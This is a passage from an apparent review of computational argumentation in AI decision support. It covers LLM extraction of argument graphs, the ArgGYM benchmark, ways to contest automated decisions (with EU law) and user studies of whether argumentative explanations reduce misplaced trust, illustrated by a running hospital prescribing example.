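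However, the model objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests for 6.2% of the correct graphs. It wrongly objected to 13.8% of correct graphs that contained an exception, compared with 5.6% of those that did not, and it sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An ordinary program finds all of these graph defects without false alarms in about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds.

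A program can enforce only the rules its designer writes down. When Bąba and Chudziak had the model write graphs, it always used permitted values in the fields that had a fixed list of them. But the field for argument schemes had no such list, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained entries there that weren't schemes.

None of these checks would catch a reversed attack in the drug example, because the graph would still be well formed. Bąba and Chudziak propose, but have not yet built, another check in which a solver flags any graph whose main claim doesn't stand. Suppose a consultant's note explains the mix-up and concludes that the patient should get X. If the model misses c's attack on b, that conclusion doesn't stand and the solver flags the graph, so either the model misread the note or the consultant made a mistake. The solver wouldn't flag the graph if the model missed b's attack on a, because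 the conclusion would still stand.

Checking the meaning requires comparing the graph with the text, and even a recent model often misses defects in a similar task. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on comparing formal translations of mathematics with their sources. The model judged whether translations were faithful with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations. If argument graphs are similar, a second model can flag a faulty graph, but a person who fixes only the defects it lists will often leave others in place.

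### Reasoning over given arguments

Deveci and colleagues released ArgGYM in September 2026 to test whether models can reason correctly when given the premises, rules and preferences. It has 1,440 instances across twelve tasks. An ASPIC+ program computes the correct results, and a second, independently written program produced the same results.

Six tasks involve analysis, such as working out which claims stand, predicting what changes after an update, or finding why a claim is defeated. To explain why the program withholds X in the drug example, a model would have to identify rule d2 as the failed step and the contraindication as its defeater. In the other six tasks, the model must construct something, such as an argument that defeats a claim or a ranking that produces a requested result. The program then adds the proposal and checks whether it works.

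The table covers some of the 18 tested models and shows the share of instances each one solved completely at its best setting. Higher levels have longer chains of reasoning and more interacting arguments.

| Model | All instances | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
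| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the best current models may do better than this.

Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit when asked to find why a claim is defeated, but it fully solved only 57.5% of instances. Qwen3.5 27B scored 88.7 for working out which claims stand, but got every claim right in only 35.8% of instances. Formatting was rarely the cause of these failures, since only 6 of 11,671 failed analysis answers in the settings that Deveci and colleagues examined were correct but in the wrong layout.

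A model that judges arguments b and c correctly but a incorrectly gets two of the three right and still gives the doctor the wrong advice. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.9% under the last-link principle but only 71.8% under weakest-link, which seemed the safer choice for prescriptions. A solver can compute the answer exactly, so there is little reason to accept such errors.

### What training improved

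Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it when the program confirmed its answers. They then tested it on 1,440 new instances and on other benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ArgGYM, all tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| ArgGYM, construction | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| ArgGYM, analysis | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| BoardgameQA (rules that conflict) | 92.8% | 93.9% |
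| δ-NLI (evidence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion) | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| Belief-R (revising earlier conclusions) | 49.9% | 49.6% |

On levels harder than any it had trained on, the model's success rose from 6.2% to 38.4%, so it did not simply memorise the training problems. But the gain was mostly in construction, and little of it carried over to other tests of defeasible reasoning. On Belief-R, the model almost never gave up an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, either before or after training. It got slightly worse on one set of questions about rules with exceptions and priorities. These results come from a single training run of one small model.

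Models' improvement at building arguments is still useful, because a solver can check the results. A doctor who doubts the advice to withhold X could ask the model what would change it. The model might suggest evidence that the entry belongs to another patient, and the solver could confirm that this would be enough to change the advice. The doctor would then have to find out whether the entry does belong to another patient.

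### Who should do which step?

| Step | Who should do it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find arguments and draft the links | language model | a person, against the source text |
| Find missing fields, broken references and forbidden cycles | ordinary program | nobody, once the program is tested |
| Compute which arguments stand and what defeats the others | solver | nobody, once the solver is tested |
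| Propose arguments that would change the verdict | language model | solver for the effect, a person for the truth |
| Set base scores and rankings | a person, with suggestions from a model | another person, if the verdict depends on them |
| Decide whether the premises are true and the arguments complete | a person | another person, if the stakes are high |

Mirsky and colleagues recommend that interfaces keep links to the evidence and let people correct premises and relations. A doctor doesn't have time to check every link in a large graph against the file, but a solver could add, remove or reverse one attack at a time, recompute the verdict, and show the doctor only the changes that affect the advice.

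Suppose the model finds a (the case for prescribing X), b (the contraindication) and c (the mix-up), but misses c's attack on b. The solver can try seven changes: adding any of the five other attacks between two different arguments, removing b's attack on a, or reversing it. Four of these would change the verdict on a. The solver would recommend X if c attacked b, or if b's attack on a were removed or reversed. It would reach no conclusion about X if a and b attacked each other. The doctor would therefore have to decide whether the mix-up counts against the contraindication, whether the contraindication counts against prescribing, and whether the case for prescribing counts against the contraindication.

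This method works only for arguments that are already in the graph. If the model never extracts c, changing the attacks won't reveal the mix-up. Running the extraction several times might help, since Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation between runs, but it can't find a mix-up that nobody recorded in the file.

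## How can a person overturn a machine's decision by argument?

A solver can show a doctor which links in a graph would change the advice, but someone still has to get the decision changed. This is technically easy if the graph computes the decision, because adding an argument or changing a score changes the result at once. Finding evidence that the decision was wrong is harder, and so is getting someone with authority to rule on the challenge.

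### The steps of a contest

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes an idealised contest in six steps. Here they are for a patient who doesn't get drug X.

| Step | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The patient learns that a system advised against X. |
| Explanation | The system cites the contraindication in the file. |
| Consideration | The patient, who knows of no such condition, decides whether to object. |
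| Challenge | The patient argues that the entry has another patient's number on it. |
| Answer | The system replies that a warning takes priority until someone disproves it. |
| Resolution | Somebody decides whether the advice stands. |

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* calls notice a prerequisite of contestability. People must learn that an automated process decided their case, wholly or partly, and the notice must be clear enough to act on. A patient who assumes that the doctor simply preferred another drug, for example, will not know to contest an automated decision.

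The second and fifth steps differ because an explanation gives the facts behind the decision, while a justification gives the norm meant to make it acceptable. The patient can attack the explanation by showing that the entry is wrong, or the justification by arguing that an unconfirmed warning shouldn't block an urgent treatment. Real contests are often long and messy. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of cases, and lists ways operators can obstruct a challenge, such as withholding information, blaming their staff or delaying.

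### What a contestable system needs

What a person needs from the four requirements for contestability (explanation, grounds, interaction and correction) depends on what they are contesting. Leofante and colleagues use the example of a program that gives loans only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. There are three things to contest:

- The output. An applicant can object to the refusal with evidence that their employer encouraged the break for training. They don't strictly need an explanation for this, although it helps to know that the break was the problem.
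- The reasoning in one case. An applicant who took parental leave can object to the step from "career break" to "not continuously employed". They have to see that step first, and a list of feature scores wouldn't show it.
- The whole model. A regulator can object that the definition of continuous employment is biased, without referring to any particular applicant.

The correction might be an exception for training and parental leave.

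Leofante and colleagues argue that computational argumentation suits all four requirements, and for correction they point to a large literature on revising argument graphs. They make a good case that argumentation is useful, but not that contestable AI "needs" it, as they claim in the paper's title. The loan program, for example, consists of three ordinary rules, and a bank could correct it by editing one. Leofante and colleagues also say that other formal methods could help and that complete systems will take considerable engineering.

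The main advantage of argumentation is that a challenge has the same form as the decision procedure, so nobody has to translate a successful objection into a change to the model. This advantage disappears if the argument graph only approximates a neural network. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about LIME and SHAP, where a person who challenges an explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built.

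### Three ways to change a result

A person can add an argument, change a base score or change a relation's weight. A weight is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an attacker's or supporter's strength before the semantics uses it. Suppose the graph contains only the case for the drug (a) and the contraindication (b), each with a base score of 0.5. DF-QuAD gives the following results.

| Change | What it would mean | Final strength of a |
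|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.25 |
| add the mix-up (c) with a base score of 0.5 | the entry may be another patient's | 0.375 |
| add c with a base score of 1 | somebody confirmed the mix-up | 0.5 |
| lower b's base score to 0.2 | the contraindication is doubtful | 0.4 |
| lower the weight of b's attack to 0.2 | the contraindication is real but matters little here | 0.45 |
| raise a's base score to 0.9 | the case for X is better than the system assumed | 0.45 |

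If the system recommends X at 0.5 or above, only the confirmed mix-up changes the advice. The other changes move the number in the same direction but record different reasons, so a doctor who picks the wrong one leaves a false statement in the graph. For example, lowering the weight would record that the patient has a contraindication that hardly matters, when the patient has none.

### Calculating what would have to change

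In a larger graph, it isn't obvious which change would produce a given result. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) show how to give the topic argument a desired strength by changing only the weights. Their program changes each weight slightly, measures how much the argument's strength changes, and adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

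In the graph with a, b and c, a has a strength of 0.375 when all base scores are 0.5 and both attacks have full weight. The doctor can raise this to 0.45 by lowering the weight of b's attack to 0.4. But no choice of weights can produce 0.6, because ignoring b's attack only returns a to its base score of 0.5, and ignoring c's attack lowers a's strength to 0.25. Yin and colleagues prove that, for the common semantics on graphs without cycles, every strength between the lowest and highest attainable values is also attainable.

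The score a user wants may be outside the attainable range. In the paper's example, a film has a score of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3, but the reported strengths imply that changing the weights can't bring the score below about 0.78. In tests on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, the program always reached its target, usually in a fraction of a second. But the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution was certain to exist.

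People often care more about which option comes first than about exact strengths. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for changes to arguments' base scores that put the options in a desired order. The user specifies which arguments may change, and they prefer solutions with a small total change.

Suppose the hospital system also considers drug Z, which has a strength of 0.4 and no attackers or supporters. Z therefore ranks above X, at 0.375. If only the base scores of b and c may change, X moves into first place when (b's base score) × (1 − c's base score) is below 0.2. It is now 0.25. There are two equally small solutions:

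- raise c's base score from 0.5 to just over 0.6
- lower b's base score from 0.5 to just under 0.4

The first means that the mix-up is more likely than the system assumed, and the second means that the contraindication is less serious or less certain. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. The doctor has to check whether the file supports one of them, and it may support neither.

Sometimes no solution exists, for example if the only arguments that may change have no path to either drug. Kampik and colleagues' search often succeeded on small layered graphs, but where they haven't proved whether a solution exists, a failed search doesn't show that there is none.

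### One decision, or the model behind many

The web system by Dejl and colleagues lets users contest a single answer. For a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", users can move a slider to change an argument's base score, or click a button to add a supporting or attacking argument. They can also write an objection in the chat. The system turns the objection into arguments and attaches them where it identifies them as relevant. The chat is easier for beginners, but users then have to check that the system attached the objection to the right argument.

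A correction of this kind affects only one graph, so a system that misread a guideline can make the same mistake with the next patient, even after a doctor points it out. ArgEval, the glioblastoma system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, is meant to prevent this. Its language model writes one general graph for each treatment. Every argument in the graph except the treatment itself has a condition, such as a patient performance score below 50. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant details from the case description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and scores the rest. A correction to the general graph therefore applies to every later patient who meets the same condition.

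The researchers tested ArgEval on nine treatments and 360 invented patients, covering every combination of selected values for age, sex, a tumour marker, performance status and tumour location. They used rules reviewed by an oncologist to label each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels. The table shows how many labels each method matched. ArgLLMs-O is a version of ArgLLMs that writes new graphs for every patient.

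| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs-O, four variants | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval, eight variants | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

ArgEval's best variant had the highest score of all, and even the variant with the longest output produced less than half as much text as the direct method with the shortest output. But some variants did very badly, and a hospital would have to know in advance which variant to use. The measure is also lenient. It accepts scores from 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", from 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe" and from 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended", so a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match every label.

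To test how a person could contest a decision, the researchers took a variant that matched 80.1% of the labels and looked at one patient for whom it ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery too high. They adjusted the base scores of the arguments about high-dose radiotherapy. They also clarified the descriptions of two patient details, because the model had failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus is a reason against surgery. These corrections raised the match rate on the full set to 87.8%, or about 250 more labels, which is about the same rate as when the same language model is asked directly.

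This shows that a correction can carry over to other cases. It is less clear how far it would carry over in a hospital, because the researchers chose the case and the corrections themselves, and a third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus. The researchers leave user studies to future work.

Mistaken corrections also carry over to other patients. Suppose a doctor finds the misfiled contraindication and lowers its base score in the general graph. The advice for this patient is now right, but the system is less cautious with every patient who really has the contraindication. A mistaken fact about one patient should be corrected in that patient's graph, and the general graph should change only to fix errors in the general reasoning. Before accepting a change to the general graph, a hospital could rerun old cases and review every recommendation that changes. This would take little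 computation if the hospital had stored the extracted details, since ArgEval needs no language model after extraction.

### Repairing an explanation

New evidence can also undermine the reasons a language model gave for its answer. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) turns such a self-explanation into a Dung argumentation framework and checks it under the grounded and preferred semantics. If new or uncertain evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, it computes the edits that restore the arguments' desired status with the least change.

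Suppose a model advises against X because the patient has a contraindication, and evidence of the mix-up then defeats that reason. If the desired status is that "withhold X" stands, a repair could keep the advice and adjust the reasons around it, which is the opposite of what a patient contesting the advice wants. If the desired status is open, the repair could show that the advice has lost its support. In both cases, the repaired explanation is consistent with the evidence but not necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning.

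### What would show that the decision was wrong?

An explanation of how to change a result doesn't show that the result was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, AIES 2026) bases its argument on the difference between seeking recourse and contesting a decision. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and asks what to change about themselves, such as which debt to pay off, while someone contesting it maintains that it was wrong from the start.

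Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €30,000, and according to a counterfactual explanation, €30,100 would have been enough. If people with such similar incomes should get the same decision, the bank is wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the person with €30,100. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model's decision nearly always stays the same. Even if a user's intuitions are correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that there is an error somewhere near their case.

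They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- Equally good models disagree. If a bank could have trained 100 equally good models and 30 of them would approve the loan, then at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is right.
- The data are wrong. If the applicant proves that an entry is false, and the model gives a different decision with the correct one, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model.
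- The model lacks relevant evidence. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts that the detection software never considered.

The first kind is the weakest, because a 30% chance of error may not persuade a bank to reverse a refusal. The second kind fits the misfiled contraindication exactly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also notes that an error can come from outside the model's internal logic.

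Defenders of argumentation can answer that Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs concern other explanation methods, and that an argument graph can naturally include the second and third kinds of evidence. A person can use the false record to attack a premise and the drafts to attack the accusation. This is a good reply, but a graph doesn't supply the evidence, and a patient can't say that an entry is false until somebody shows it to them. Freiesleben and colleagues also criticise Algocate, an earlier system for contesting decisions, because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. Many argumentation systems need much the same, and language models now supply it, but they make the errors described earlier.

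### What European law provides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to express their point of view on, and contest, certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but it contains little detail on how a contest should work. The article generally doesn't apply if a doctor decides after reading a system's advice, although in 2023 the EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores.

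The Court's judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, strengthened the right to information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations can leave a person unable to show that a decision was wrong.

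Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to more: the data used, a chance to test the model with other inputs, and information about whether equally good models give different results. Companies may object that providing this is expensive and exposes their models.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, if the system is on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Those affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't itself require anyone to reverse a bad decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

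### Who rules on the challenge, and who may edit the graph?

Diakopoulos objects that AI systems can't and shouldn't judge challenges to themselves. Suppose a patient reports the mix-up, and the language model that wrote the case against X gives the report a base score of 0.5. The case for X rises to 0.375, which is below the threshold, so the challenge fails. The system applied its rules correctly, but it also set the report's score.

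Designers can address this by separating the calculation from the ruling, so that a records officer checks the patient numbers and sets the base score, and the program only works out what follows. This fits *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, which lists separation of powers and access to independent information among the requirements for public contestability. The officer would also need the authority to change the decision. The arrangement is still weak if the officer works for the organisation that made the mistake and has an interest in hiding it. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct result, and leave open who should mediate when they don't.

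A system that lets people correct its decisions also lets them make bad corrections. A doctor who wants to prescribe X can change the base score of the case for it from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises its final strength from 0.375 to 0.6 without addressing the contraindication. Yin and colleagues' program would find weights that produce a harmful result as easily as a correct one, if the result is attainable. Requiring people to add arguments instead of moving sliders doesn't solve this, since a made-up supporting argument with a base score of 0.5 raises the final strength to 0.625.

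As a safeguard, a hospital could use Kampik and colleagues' list of arguments that may change to set permissions, so that a doctor can dispute the file entry but can't alter the base score of the drug they prefer. It could also require a reason for every edit and have a second person score new arguments. Without editable arguments, many systems would have an override button instead. A doctor can force a bad result with that button too, and it leaves no argument for a colleague to check.

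## Do argumentative explanations help people judge?

A doctor will use an editable graph or an override button only after noticing that the advice may be wrong. Explanations should help with this, and the most important test is whether they lead people to reject more bad advice without also rejecting more good advice. The evidence is thin because most experiments measured something easier, such as whether people liked an explanation. In the experiment that comes closest to this test, people who saw arguments for and against an AI's answer judged it slightly more accurately than people who saw only the answer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

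### Four outcomes

Researchers often run four outcomes together.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can still go wrong in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | ratings | The doctor likes a fluent argument for the wrong drug. |
| Understanding it | a test | The doctor knows exactly why the system withholds X, but not that the entry is another patient's. |
| Trusting the system | ratings, or how often people follow the advice | The doctor follows bad advice more often. |
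| Telling right answers from wrong ones | how often people accept each | The doctor does well on test cases and worse on real ones. |

Only the last requires researchers to include wrong answers and know which they are. The robot experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues, for example, tested understanding but gave participants no errors to catch.

### What physicians liked

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians at two German hospitals to rate explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like an epileptic one but has psychological causes. The researchers used templates to turn the output of standard explanation methods into three kinds of argument.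 For a patient with epilepsy, these would be:

- attribution: two features of the case make epilepsy the most likely diagnosis
- counterfactual: if one pair of features had been different, the diagnosis would have been fainting, and if another pair had been different, a psychogenic seizure
- exclusion: one pair of features rules out fainting, and another pair rules out a psychogenic seizure

The physicians found the attribution arguments the most comprehensible and the most plausible. This is some evidence against the view that people want contrastive explanations, because only the other two kinds of argument deal with the alternatives. But those two kinds were also about twice as long as the attribution arguments. When the physicians wrote their own explanations, they most often said that the case was typical, and next most often ruled out other diagnoses. So they may have disliked the templates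 more than the idea of contrastive explanation.

Most of the physicians would not use any of the three kinds to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases.

These ratings don't show whether the arguments would help anyone find an error. The physicians hardly needed help, since all of them gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. The researchers had also edited the attribution arguments, replacing any feature that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis with a less influential one from the list. This made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. If a system relied on the patient's ward, the edit would remove the doctor's best clue that something was wrong.

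People in other situations may prefer counterfactual explanations. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026), a Korean newspaper article, describes an experiment by Australian researchers with 1,107 delivery riders. The riders accepted a fine from an AI system more readily if the explanation described how they could have avoided it, or if it gave the exact details of their late delivery. Riders who got both were more inclined to reject the fine, which the researchers attributed to overload. Accepting a fine also doesn't mean that the rider deserved it.

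### Feeling that one understands

People can also be wrong about whether they understand an explanation. Rago, Palfi and colleagues studied this with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). Participants read about fictional patients and saw the cancer risk that a program called QCancer predicted for each patient. Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and measures how much the predicted risk changes. The Occlusion-1 results were shown either as a chart or as text. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation.

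| Explanation | Felt understanding, public (out of 10) | Felt understanding, medical students (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Only the text had a statistically significant advantage over the SHAP chart, and it had one in both groups. The researchers then tested understanding by asking participants to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions. They found no evidence that people understood one method better than the other. Only the medical students reading Occlusion-1 explanations did reliably better than guessing, and the reported odds imply they were right only about 39% of the time.

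Most participants could still name the most important feature, which had the longest bar in the chart. Among participants from the public, 72% got it right in at least three of four explanations, as did 86% of the medical students. But most participants couldn't say what the length of the bar meant.

Misreading the percentages can matter. One fictional patient, a 65-year-old smoker, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the Occlusion-1 text, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.8 percentage points and her age by 28.7. Someone who reads these figures as shares of the total would add them up to almost 60%. The figures overlap because the factors reinforce each other, so removing either one removes most of the risk.

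Rago and colleagues tested lists of feature scores, so their results may not carry over to argument graphs. But a graph with base scores, final strengths and attribution scores has at least as many numbers to misread. A doctor who sees 0.375 next to "give X" could mistake it for the probability that X is the right drug.

### Fewer appeals

Trust is the outcome most likely to mislead, because an increase looks like a success whether or not the system deserves it. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported on an experiment in which 859 British adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court ruling that a judge had made with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another read how the AI worked, and a third read how it had reached its recommendation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release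 about the study, gives these results on seven-point scales:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. A study of 189 people in Dutch criminal cases, *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, is consistent with this finding. Defendants who felt that the court had treated them fairly were less inclined to protest against the outcome, although this correlation doesn't show that feeling fairly treated was the cause.

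Respect is valuable in itself, and a court that explains its rulings may spare people hopeless appeals. But people can feel respected by a court that has made a mistake, and an appeal is one of the main ways to correct it. A good explanation should make people less likely to appeal against correct rulings and more likely to appeal against wrong ones. The experiment couldn't distinguish these effects because the imagined rulings were neither right nor wrong. This gap is common in the field. *AI and justice* (2026), a research review from the Nuffield Foundation, concludes that evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well, but cover comprehension, fairness and legitimacy too little.

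Explanations also differ in how much they give people to check. A patient who reads that the system "weighs all relevant medical information" may give up, but one who reads that it found a contraindication in their file can reply that they don't have that condition.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, directly measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Participants earned an extra $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers chose people who knew enough to follow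 an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

In the five conditions, participants saw:

- only the answer
- the answer and the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought)
- the answer and a summary of that trace
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

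Misplaced trust, which the researchers call false trust, is the share of wrong answers among those that participants accepted.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Misplaced trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
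| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The two-sided explanations had the lowest misplaced trust and tied for the highest accuracy. Reasoning traces separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with a gap of 21.0 points compared with 20.8 for two-sided explanations. The figures therefore don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the researchers write that only two-sided explanations did both. Misplaced trust was highest for the answer alone, which the researchers suggest was because people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't assess a bare answer. Yet they also say that traces and one-sided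 explanations increased misplaced trust compared with the answer alone.

The differences are also too small to rule out chance in an experiment of this size. Palod and colleagues don't report significance tests, but the counts can be calculated from their percentages. With two-sided explanations, 45 of the 110 accepted answers were wrong, compared with 52 of 110 for the answer alone. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.34, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the explanations had no effect. Comparing two-sided with one-sided explanations gives a p-value of about 0.63. The test treats all judgements as independent, but each participant made eight of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. To detect a drop from 47.3% to 40.9% reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 200 people per condition instead of 25.

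People accepted more right answers when they saw a reasoning trace (p of about 0.03) or a one-sided explanation (p of about 0.04) than when they saw the answer alone. Both of these differences fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with this many possible comparisons, one or two such results could occur by chance.

The main argument for two-sided explanations is that people accepted fewer wrong answers with them (46.9%) than with one-sided explanations (58.0%). This difference is plausible, but it isn't statistically significant either (p of about 0.12). It would matter most where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a dangerous drug. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with reasoning traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. Both are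 worse than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer, although people would presumably learn to trust a more reliable system.

How helpful participants found an explanation was a poor guide to its value. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after seeing the finished answers, so they contained no information about how DeepSeek R1 had reached those answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. But with two-sided explanations, they were right more often when they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't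 (50.9%).

People who already knew how to solve a problem may not benefit from two-sided explanations. In this smaller group, accuracy was 61.5% with them and 80.0% with the answer alone. If this result holds up, weak objections could make an experienced doctor doubt a sound judgement.

The objections in the experiment were indeed often weak, judging by the researchers' published example. In it, the model solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were that somebody might mishandle a substitution, make a mistake when integrating by parts or forget a factor of one half. None of these general warnings identifies a mistake in the solution. Like a critical question in ASPIC+, such a warning can't defeat an argument by itself. The experiment tested the idea of showing both sides, but it had no argument graph, no replies to objections and no program to compute which arguments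 stand, so computational argumentation might do better or worse.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Even a two-sided explanation comes with an answer that people may fixate on. Tim Miller, whose survey of how people explain things shaped much of this field, therefore proposed evaluative AI. Such a system presents the evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one, and the person decides. In the hospital example, the screen would show "give X", "give Z" and "wait for another test" side by side, instead of "withhold X" followed by reasons.

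Miller also co-wrote the 2026 position paper in which Yin and colleagues rank three treatments by argument strength. They cite studies in which people shown a recommendation and then an explanation either relied too much on the recommendation or dismissed it without much thought. Earlier versions of evaluative AI calculated how strongly each piece of evidence counted for or against each hypothesis, or had a language model write the pros and cons in conversation. Yin and colleagues propose turning the hypotheses and evidence into arguments in a weighted QBAF, where pros become supports and cons become attacks.

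An argumentative explanation improves on a list of pros and cons by showing how one piece of evidence bears on another. A list for drug X would put the contraindication under "against", but it would have no column for the mix-up, which only attacks the contraindication. A hypothesis can also serve as evidence for another hypothesis. In the paper's medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments, so a doctor who disagrees with a treatment can trace it back to the diagnosis and the symptoms behind it.

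Yin and colleagues then rank the hypotheses by their final strengths. This brings back part of the problem, because a busy doctor may treat the first option as a recommendation. In their example, two treatments tie for first, so a tiny change in one base score could put either one alone at the top. They list robustness to small changes among the principles a ranking should satisfy, but say it is unclear whether existing semantics satisfy it.

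A designer could leave out the ranking, show the options in random order and ask the doctor to choose before revealing any strengths. It is unclear whether this improves decisions, because the position paper includes no experiment with users, and Palod and colleagues always showed the AI's answer. The doctor would also have to read the evidence for every option, which takes longer than checking a single recommendation.

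### Do people accept the arguments that a program accepts?

An argument graph won't explain a program's verdict to someone who draws a different conclusion from the same arguments. Researchers have therefore compared people's judgements with the results of the formal semantics.

In 2010, Rahwan and colleagues tested people's judgements on two small graphs, one like the drug example and one like the case of the two clerks who disagree about whose contraindication it is. All the standard semantics give the same result for the first graph. For the second, the preferred semantics, which accepts the case for X, predicted people's judgements better than the cautious grounded semantics.

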